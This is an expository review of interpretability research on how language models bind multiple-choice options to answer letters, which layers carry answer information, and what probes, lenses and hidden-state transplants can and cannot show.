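A model can pick the right option and still fail to match it to its letter, a step researchers call symbol binding. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tested several sizes of Chinchilla, a closed Google DeepMind model, on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when they compared the letters and 32% when they compared the options' texts, so it had a little knowledge that it couldn't turn into a letter. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% and 65% on the same two measures. It was also the only size to beat guessing on a task that needs no knowledge, finding the option that repeats a given word.

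### Attention heads that copy a letter

Binding requires moving information between tokens, which only attention does. Each layer has several attention heads. At the last token of the prompt, a head computes a vector called a query and takes its dot product with another vector, called a key, from every token so far. The head then copies information mainly from the tokens whose keys give the largest dot products.

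In Chinchilla 70B, Lieberum and colleagues found a group of heads, which they call correct-letter heads, that attend from the last token to the correct letter and raise that letter's logit. Each letter comes before its option's text, so the hidden state at the letter can't reflect what the text says. Much of this information reaches the correct-letter heads from other heads, called content gatherers, which attend to the end of the correct option's text. The correct-letter heads seem to identify the letter by something like its position in the list, but this explained only part of their behaviour when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters.

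In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) ran the same question through open-weight models twice, with the correct option in a different place each time, and copied the last token's hidden state from one run into the other. In Olmo 7B Instruct, copying it at layer 24 of 32 was enough to switch the answer, and a single attention head in that layer was responsible. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the model first favoured A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and changed to the right label only at layer 29. One explanation they offer is that layer 24 encodes the option's position in the list and layer 29 encodes the label at that position.

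### Reading the choice before the answer

Both studies focus on the last token, but a model could settle on an option earlier. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt look for the choice at earlier tokens in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They use 2,365 science questions from ARC-Easy and 100 questions that only require copying a colour, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" Every prompt ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter.

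They train two types of linear probe on 90% of the ARC-Easy questions:

- The per-option probe reads the hidden state at the line break after each option and gives that option a score.
- The winner probe reads a token that comes after all the options and picks one of four answers. The tokens are the line break after the last option, the word "Answer", the colon and the opening bracket.

The paper is inconsistent about the training labels. In the formal definition, the per-option probe's label marks the correct option, but in the description of the experiment it marks the option the model will select. In the introduction, the winner probe's label is the letter the model outputs, but in the description of the method it is the correct option.

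The choice of label matters only on questions the model gets wrong, as with Park and colleagues' two probes. These questions are probably a small share of ARC-Easy. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) measured 93% accuracy for the larger Llama 3.1 8B in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that trace how models work. But only the wrong answers could show whether a model had chosen the right option and then given the wrong letter.

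The per-option probe was weak in early layers and strong from the middle layers onwards. It also ranked the correct colour first on every colour question in the middle and late layers, without any training on that task. However, the correct colour is the only option that the question mentions, so a probe that detects repeated words would also get every question right.

The winner probe could decode the answer from the middle layers at the line break after the last option, before the model had reached the word "Answer". At the answer prompt, accuracy stayed low until the later layers, then rose sharply.

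### Reassigning the letters

In an ordinary prompt, the second option is always B. A probe that predicts B could therefore be detecting either the option's position or its letter. To distinguish these possibilities, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters, left the option texts in their original order, and tested the same probes without retraining them.

Suppose the object is white and the shuffled list reads (A) grey, (D) white, (C) black, (B) brown. The correct option is still the second one, but its letter is now D. If the model answers correctly, the two-stage account predicts the following:

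| What is read | Token | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Per-option probe | Line break after each option | Highest score after "white" |
| Winner probe, middle layers | Line break after the last option | B, meaning the second option |
| Winner probe, late layers | Opening bracket | D, meaning the letter D |
| Letter logits | Opening bracket | D |

The B in the second row correctly identifies the answer's position but not its letter, so scoring it against the letters would wrongly suggest that the model had chosen brown. A probe that reads only positions should match the correct letter on about a quarter of the shuffled prompts, because a random shuffle leaves an option with its old letter about that often.

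The results fit these predictions. At the line break after the last option, the winner probe did well in the middle layers when Wong and colleagues scored it by position, but its accuracy collapsed in every layer when they scored it by letter. Near the answer, the probe's predictions in the late layers almost always matched the letter and no longer matched the position. The models apparently represent the position of the chosen option first and its letter later.

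### Moving hidden states between prompts

A probe can read information that the model never uses, so Wong and colleagues also tested whether changing it changes the answer. They ran a "clean" prompt, in which white is option B, and an altered one in which white and brown have swapped either their letters or their places. In both altered versions, white is option D. They then copied part of a hidden state from the clean run into the altered run and measured how far the logit of B, the clean answer, returned to its clean value:

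faithfulness = (patched logit − altered logit) / (clean logit − altered logit)

If B has a logit of 18 in the clean run, 12 in the altered run and 15 after the copying, the faithfulness is 3/6 = 0.5.

For the per-option probe, they changed only the hidden state's coordinate along the probe's direction w, which has length 1:

new state = altered state + (clean score − altered score) w

They matched the options in two ways, by text or by letter. Matching by text copies white's score to white, and matching by letter copies it to whichever option now has the letter B. For comparison, they also copied the full hidden state:

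| What is copied, and where to | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, places swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, places swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score, same text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Probe score, same letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Full state, same text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Full state, same letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the models use the scores, but they don't show that the scores are tied to letters. Wong and colleagues take them as a sign of such a tie, but a score that only measured correctness would produce much the same pattern. White is the right answer in both prompts, so copying its score to itself should change very little. Copying by letter makes brown, which is now option B, look correct and white look incorrect.

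The third row is more informative about letters. Only the letters have changed there, so white keeps its text and position, yet the full state from the clean run still moves the answer to B. The state at the end of an option must therefore contain information about that option's letter, long before the model has to answer. Llama's low value of 0.18 is harder to explain. Wong and colleagues suggest that a full state taken from a different text does not fit its new context.

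For the winner probe, they replaced the part of the hidden state in the span of its four weight rows. This had almost no effect on the answer at the line break after the last option, where the probe had read the winning position well. It had a large effect only at the opening bracket, where faithfulness exceeded 1.

So the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses the decision the probe finds after the last option. The last token could instead collect the scores from the individual options, where patching did work, and the earlier decision could be a by-product. Or the model may use a part of the state that the probe's four rows miss.

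Mueller and colleagues provide better causal evidence that position comes before letter. They took pairs of prompts in which the correct answers differ in both position and letter. For example, one prompt might label its options A, B, C and D, with the second correct, while the other labels them K, P, W and T, with the third correct. After a transplant from the second prompt into the first, the model should answer C, the first prompt's third letter, if the transplant carries only the position, and W if it carries the letter.

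Mueller and colleagues searched the hidden states for subspaces that have these effects. At the best layer for ARC-Easy, transplanting the position gave the predicted answer 84% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 88% in Gemma 2 2B. Transplanting the letter did so 99% and 94% of the time, respectively. These averages include easier pairs in which only the position or only the letters differ. They also exclude questions that the model got wrong in either prompt, so the results describe how binding works when it succeeds.

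### The right option with the wrong letter

If position and letter are separate, a model can choose white and still answer B. A probe for the chosen position would then recover the model's correct choice even though the letter logits are wrong. Arbitrary labels can cause this mismatch on a large scale, as in the reversed margins of Qwen3-4B. A strong preference for one letter could also override a correct choice.

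Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, read the choice from a single attention head in the middle layers. With q for the head's query at the last token and k(i) for its key at the line break after option i, the score is

score(i) = q · k(i)

They leave out the adjustment that models normally make for the distance between tokens, and pick the head that does best on 5% of the questions. The table compares this head with the highest letter logit, in per cent correct, for two base models. HaluDialogue is the part of HaluEval that consists of dialogues:

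| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, output | Llama 3.1 8B, one head | Llama 3.1 70B, output | Llama 3.1 70B, one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.1 | 62.5 | 72.9 | 75.9 |
| CosmosQA | 80.7 | 84.2 | 88.9 | 91.3 |
| HellaSwag | 39.2 | 64.0 | 69.5 | 85.2 |
| HaluDialogue | 51.5 | 56.1 | 18.9 | 68.7 |

A trained probe can learn facts about a benchmark from its labels, but this method can learn very little from them. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so picking one conveys at most ten bits of information, and the head's score comes almost entirely from the model. When Tulchinskii and colleagues switched off all the heads that scored above chance, the model's accuracy fell almost to chance, so the model depends on those heads.

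The comparison still unfairly favours the heads. Every question had two extra options, "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct. Using labelled questions to choose heads favours those that avoid these options, while the output has no such advantage. Comparing only the logits of A to D would have easily fixed this. PriDe, which corrects for letter preferences, narrowed the gap, and with worked examples in the prompt it slightly outperformed the head.

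Other processes can keep a correct answer from reaching the output. For some questions in a harmful context, a feature linked to refusals stops the relevant heads from attending to the correct option, according to research in the online interpretability journal Transformer Circuits Thread.

With ordinary letters, binding is probably not the main source of errors in capable models. Many of the models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested were perfect or nearly perfect at the colour task but did much worse on MMLU and HellaSwag. They could evidently match an option to its letter, so their mistakes on the harder benchmarks must come mostly from difficulty answering the questions. The matching skill seems to appear quite suddenly in training. The base version of Olmo 7B rose from near chance to almost 100% accuracy on the colour task between steps 80,000 and 100,000.

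It is hard to measure how often binding fails on real questions, because neither the model's output letters nor the true answers reliably show which option the model chose. A probe trained on the output letters learns the wrong target whenever binding fails, and one trained on the true answers may find the right option even when the model had settled on another. Shuffling the letters several times would help. If the model keeps choosing the same option whatever its letter, binding works, and if it keeps choosing the same letter whatever the option, binding fails.

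### Does each option carry a correctness score?

The per-option probe suggests that models might answer using a "correct answer feature", a direction in the hidden state at the end of each option that measures how good the option is. The model would then pick the option with the highest value. The LessWrong post *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that this can't be the main mechanism.

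Part of the argument follows from causal attention, which lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens. The state at the end of an option therefore can't depend on anything that comes later. Suppose the question asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, and the first option is "rock". The state at the end of that option can't determine whether it wins, because that depends on whether the second option is "paper" or "scissors". The same problem affects every option if the question comes after the list.

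The post also compares prompts that start with the question and prompts that start with the options. It uses three combinations of Llama 3 family model and task, including Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on ARC-Easy, with at least 90% accuracy in both orders. For each order, the author listed the attention heads that together make up 80% of the direct contribution to the correct letter's logit. The two lists were nearly identical, and the top heads ranked the same in both. When the options come first, the model cannot compute a correctness score at the end of each option because it has not yet read the question. The author therefore infers that the models mainly use some other mechanism in both cases.

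This inference is weaker than the logical argument because the lists rank heads by their direct effect on the output. Heads that find the letter of the chosen option would rank high no matter how the model chose it. A head that helps choose the option may work mostly through other heads, like the most important content gatherer in Chinchilla, which had a small direct effect but a very large total effect. The experiment therefore shows that models probably bind letters the same way in both orders, but it gives much less evidence about how they choose.

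Requiring 90% accuracy in both orders also excludes the models that depend most on seeing the question first. In one of the post's tests, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.6% to 55.2% when the options came first. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, found a similar drop when they moved a background passage instead of the question. Accuracy was more than 14 points higher with the passage before the question and options than after them, which they attribute mainly to the options' tokens being unable to attend to a passage that comes later. Models evidently benefit from processing the options after the information needed to judge them.

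The post allows that models may use such a feature in some cases, or as an aid. That is compatible with most of the two-stage account, since a model can choose a position and then look up its letter without scoring each option separately. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the hidden state after the last option can draw on both hands. But the timing that Wong and colleagues describe, with the winner already readable after the last option, can't hold for every prompt.

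A matching process at the last token would work whether the question or the options came first. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that the content gatherer heads use a compressed version of the question as their query and compare it with a separate summary of each option. Tulchinskii and colleagues' head scores also compare the last token with the end of each option, which would fit this idea. If the idea is right, a probe at the line breaks would not find the correct answer when the options come first, even on questions the model goes on to answer correctly.

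## Which layers carry the most answer information

If a model first selects an option and only later identifies its letter, the best layer to probe should depend on what the probe is trained to predict. A probe for the correct option might work best halfway through the model, while a probe for the letter might need the later layers. Several studies compare layers, but they probe different tokens and define "the answer" differently, so their results can't be compared directly.

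### Probes and lenses

Most researchers train a separate linear probe on every layer and compare the scores. A quicker method, the logit lens, needs no training. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It takes the hidden state after an early layer and sends it straight to the model's last step, skipping all the layers in between:

lens logits at layer l = U · norm(h(l))

U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual logits. Unlike a probe, it needs no training on labelled questions.

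But a weak reading doesn't show that a layer lacks the answer, because U only fits the form that information has at the end of the model. Suppose the hidden state at layer 20 is (0, 3) when B is correct and (0, −3) when A is correct, and the difference between the unembedding rows for B and A is (1, 0). The lens then uses only the first number, which is always 0, so it can't distinguish A from B. A probe with the weights (0, 1) gets every question right. If a later layer copies the second number into the first, the lens starts to work, even though the answer was already present at layer 20.

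The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, first fits a linear map for each layer:

tuned lens logits at layer l = U · norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l))

Training adjusts A and b until the resulting probabilities match the model's final probabilities. In the example, training could make A move the second number into the first position. But the tuned lens still learns to predict the model's output. If a hidden state contains a correct answer that the model later drops, the tuned lens isn't trained to find it. Only a probe trained on correct answers can.

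Chételat and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 3 70B at the last token of the prompt. On all six of their benchmarks, accuracy stayed low up to layer 35 of 80 and then jumped almost to its final level. The benchmarks include algebra problems, medical questions and passages about everyday life, so if the jump marked where the model computes the answer, we would expect it to come at different layers for different subjects. A step that all six benchmarks share, such as turning a choice into a letter, better explains why the jump comes at the same layer.

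They also measured how much their trained predictor depends on each of the language model's 80 layers. For every layer, they added up the squared derivatives of the predictor's output with respect to the 8,192 entries of the hidden state. The earliest layers had the least influence, and the middle and later layers had about equal influence. Neighbouring layers hold much the same information, and training can divide the weight between them in many ways, so equal influence doesn't mean that the layers hold equal amounts of information.

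### Six sets of results

Two studies from 2026 probed many layers of newer or larger models. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, had two reasoning models reason through factual questions and trained probes to predict whether their answers would be right. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used statements that were true, false or neither. Those that were neither were claims about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

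| Study and model | What they read | Token | Layers | Depth fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chételat and colleagues, Llama 3 70B | Answer letter, with the logit lens | Last token of the prompt | Jump at 35 of 80 | 0.44 |
| Armstrong and colleagues, five models | Mean difference between correct and incorrect answers | Last token of question plus candidate | Best layer differs by model | 0.56–0.70 |
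| *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Qwen3-0.6B | Whether a conclusion is valid | Answer token | Weak through 4, flat from 16, 18 selected, of 28 | 0.14, 0.57, 0.64 |
| Park and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct option and chosen option | Last token before the answer | 19 to 27 of 28, depending on benchmark | 0.68–0.96 |
| Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | Whether the answer is right, after reasoning | Last token before the answer | Best from 21 to 27 of 40 | 0.53–0.68 |
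| Xi and colleagues, Ministral-3-8B | Same | Same | Best from 20 to 24 of 34 | 0.59–0.71 |
| Dies and colleagues, 12 models | True, false or neither | Highest-scoring token of the statement | Best layer differs by model and topic | 0.23–0.73 |

The fractions can be off by one layer because some researchers count layers from zero and others from one. The entry for Qwen 2.5 7B may be further off. The model has 28 layers, as Dies and colleagues list, but Armstrong and colleagues give it 32 and report the best result at a depth fraction of 0.70. If their software used the correct number, that result came from layer 19. If it used 32, the result came from layer 22, and the range in the table should end at that layer's actual depth fraction, 0.79.

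Armstrong and colleagues call a depth of 65 to 70% universally best, but their data support this only weakly. They tried seven depths from 0.60 to 0.90, so they can't tell whether earlier layers would have done better. Accuracy also differs little near the peak. For Gemma 2 2B, the direction scored 66.5% on ARC-Challenge at a depth of 0.70 and 67.8% at 0.75. For Llama 3.2 1B, they selected the layer at 0.60, where accuracy was 44.7%. They report 53.2% at 0.75, but that is the layer with the suspicious figures mentioned earlier.

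Park and colleagues select late layers partly because of their selection method. They first keep only the layers where the prediction probe is right more than 85% of the time on validation questions, then pick those with the best knowledge probe. The first step could exclude an earlier layer that contains just as much information about the correct option.

The validity probe on Qwen3-0.6B has the clearest layer-by-layer curve. Its AUROC is between 0.50 and 0.60 through layer 4, climbs in the middle layers and stays at 0.95 to 0.96 from layer 16 on. The early layers score well below the 0.76 that word overlap alone achieves, so the validity information must develop later in the model.

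Middle layers often work best for tasks other than identifying correct answers, too. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used the output of every layer to represent texts in 32 tasks such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, often a layer around the middle. They suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised in predicting the next token. A correctness probe that does best at a depth of 0.6 may therefore do so only because the layers there are good for most purposes.

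"Answer information" can also include information about whether a question is easy for the model. Xi and colleagues used their probes to pick one of several answers that Qwen3-14B had sampled for the same TriviaQA question. Accuracy was between 74.8% and 77.8% at all 40 layers, compared with 72.9% for an average sample. The probes mostly distinguish questions the model can answer from those it can't, and at no layer are they very good at picking the right answer from the samples.

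### Does the content come before the letter?

In Park and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, the knowledge probe's accuracy rises steadily and then levels off in the later layers. The prediction probe's accuracy is lower at first and then rises abruptly. This pattern is consistent with the model evaluating the options before selecting its answer.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because both probes predict one of four options, so neither can separate the content of an option from its position or letter. Many of the correct answers in TruthfulQA can also be guessed from the wording of the options, and a probe might detect such clues before the model has computed whether any of the claims are true.

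Wong, Nouwen and Gatt separated position from letter by shuffling the letters, and found that the position was readable in the middle layers and the letter only near the end. The logit lens on Llama 3 70B seems to contradict this, because it finds the right letter at a depth of only 0.44, but that experiment used ordinary letters in their ordinary order. Even with the unusual labels in Wiegreffe and colleagues' test, Olmo 7B at first favoured A to D, so perhaps choosing the second position already raises the logit of B because second options are usually called B. The jump at layer 35 would then show when Llama has chosen a position. Repeating the lens experiment with shuffled letters would test this explanation. If it is right, the lens should first favour the usual letter for the chosen position, and the correct letter should win only in later layers.

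It is less clear whether the model judges content before it chooses a position. Most of the studies that score one candidate or statement at a time, which involve no letters, find the best layer somewhere in the middle, which is consistent with judging content first. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, Dies and colleagues' probes for statements about cities and medicines did best at the 35th of 80 layers, the same depth at which the lens finds the letters in Llama 3 70B. The best layer isn't necessarily the first useful one, so content could still come first. A proper test would require probes for content, position and letter on the same model and prompts, and none of these studies trained all three.

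### Choosing the layer without inflating the score

Picking the best layer on the test questions inflates a probe's score, because the top layer's score is partly luck. The inflation shrinks as the number of questions grows. With 28 equally good, independent layers and a true accuracy of 60%, it would average about seven percentage points for 200 test questions and one point for 10,000. Researchers often try several token positions and regularisation strengths as well, which increases the inflation. Xi and colleagues, for example, considered seven token positions before settling on one.

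A separate validation set solves the problem if there are enough questions. With fewer questions, researchers can use nested selection, as *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* does. For the study's 30 logical structures, the procedure has four steps:

1. Set one structure aside.
2. Compare the layers by cross-validation on the other 29, training on some of these structures and testing on the rest.
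3. Train a probe at the winning layer on all 29, and test it on the structure set aside in the first step.
4. Repeat this for each of the 30 structures.

The structures used to test a probe are never used to choose its layer. This procedure selected layer 18 all 30 times, and ordinary selection, which lacks this separation, gave the same AUROC to within 0.001. Because the curve across layers was flat and there were many questions, chance could do little to inflate the selected layer's score. It would have a larger effect with a jagged curve and a few hundred questions.

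### Late layers and new questions

A layer chosen on a separate validation set can still work on only one benchmark. Xi and colleagues trained their probes on TriviaQA and tested them on three other sets of factual questions. Performance on those sets got worse in layers closer to the output, and they conclude that probes on late layers overfit more easily. One possible reason is that hidden states near the output contain more detail about the particular words the model is about to write, and a probe can fit that detail instead of signs of correctness.

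Results on TriviaQA alone weren't enough to choose the safest probe either. For each model, Xi and colleagues collected 40 combinations of layer and other settings that did almost equally well on TriviaQA. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a probe's stated probabilities and how often the answers were right. On EntityQuestions, another set of factual questions, the error for Qwen3-14B was 0.014 with the selected probe and 0.079 with the worst of the 40. The confidence the model stated in words had a much larger error of 0.529.

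Probes on late layers don't always transfer badly to other tasks. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probes trained on one reasoning task and tested on others had an average AUROC of 0.648 at layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.674 at layer 31, the second-to-last. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the layer made almost no difference. However, these probes predict whether a hidden state will help in another run, rather than the answer itself, and the study compared only three late layers.

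The best depth also varies by model and topic. Dies and colleagues chose the layer separately for each of their 12 models and three topics, without using the test statements. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, the best layer was the 18th for word definitions and the 35th for the other two topics. In Qwen 2.5 72B, which also has 80, the best layers were between the 50th and the 58th. All three Qwen models did best at 52% to 73% of their depth, while the three Llama models ranged from 23% to 63%. Some of this variation may be chance, because when layers perform about equally well, small differences determine which one scores highest. Still, probing every model at 65% of its depth would be far from the best layer in several of these cases.

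### Hidden states from reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, there are many more tokens to read from, as well as a choice of layer. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, looked for answers in the reasoning tokens by moving hidden states between runs. They ran each GSM8K problem twice, with one prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for the answer only. They then replaced the hidden state of the last prompt token in the answer-only run with that of one reasoning token, taken from the same layer, and let the model continue.

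The share of transplants that led to the right answer varied moderately by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was lowest at layer 5 (18.2%) and highest at layer 17 of 32 (32.7%). In Qwen 2.5 7B, it rose from 24.4% at layer 7 to 35.3% at the last layer.

At least one hidden-state transplant worked for more than 99% of the problems, even though Llama got only 8.7% right with the direct prompt and 84.6% with reasoning. But each problem had well over 2,000 attempts. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the successful hidden states with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the transplants still worked, so about a fifth of the successes didn't depend on what the state contained.

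Many of the other transplants may have worked by making the model reason, since it could write up to 400 tokens afterward. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but 10.8% of the time when it gave only a short final answer, which is hardly more often than without a transplant. The hidden states that worked best came from the first quarter of the reasoning, before the model had finished the calculation. The transplanted states seem to contain a good start on the problem more often than the solution.

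The November 2026 follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extends this to 25 tasks, most of them multiple-choice, but uses only late layers. On average, 17% of the reasoning states recovered the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama's share ranged from 4% on a task about geometric shapes to 47% on true-or-false logic expressions. At least one state worked on 96% of the questions with Llama and 97% with Qwen, but each question had about 200 states to try. A typical transplant lowered accuracy, since the direct prompt alone gets 46% right with Llama and 52% with Qwen.

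For each question, the researchers then averaged the states that had worked, subtracted half the average of those that had failed, and turned the direct prompt's last hidden state to point in the resulting direction. Accuracy rose to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, compared with 69% and 77% with reasoning. The models wrote an average of 19 tokens per question, about a tenth as many as with reasoning.

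These directions can't serve as evidence that the model knew the answers, because sorting the states into successes and failures requires the answer key. On a question with four options, states that lead to B count as successes if B is correct, whatever the reason. Averaging the directions over all questions of a task did not improve accuracy over the direct prompt. The researchers also trained a regression model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, and accuracy again stayed at the level of the direct prompt. A hidden state that produces the right answer exists for most questions, but nobody has found it without letting the model reason or using the answer key.
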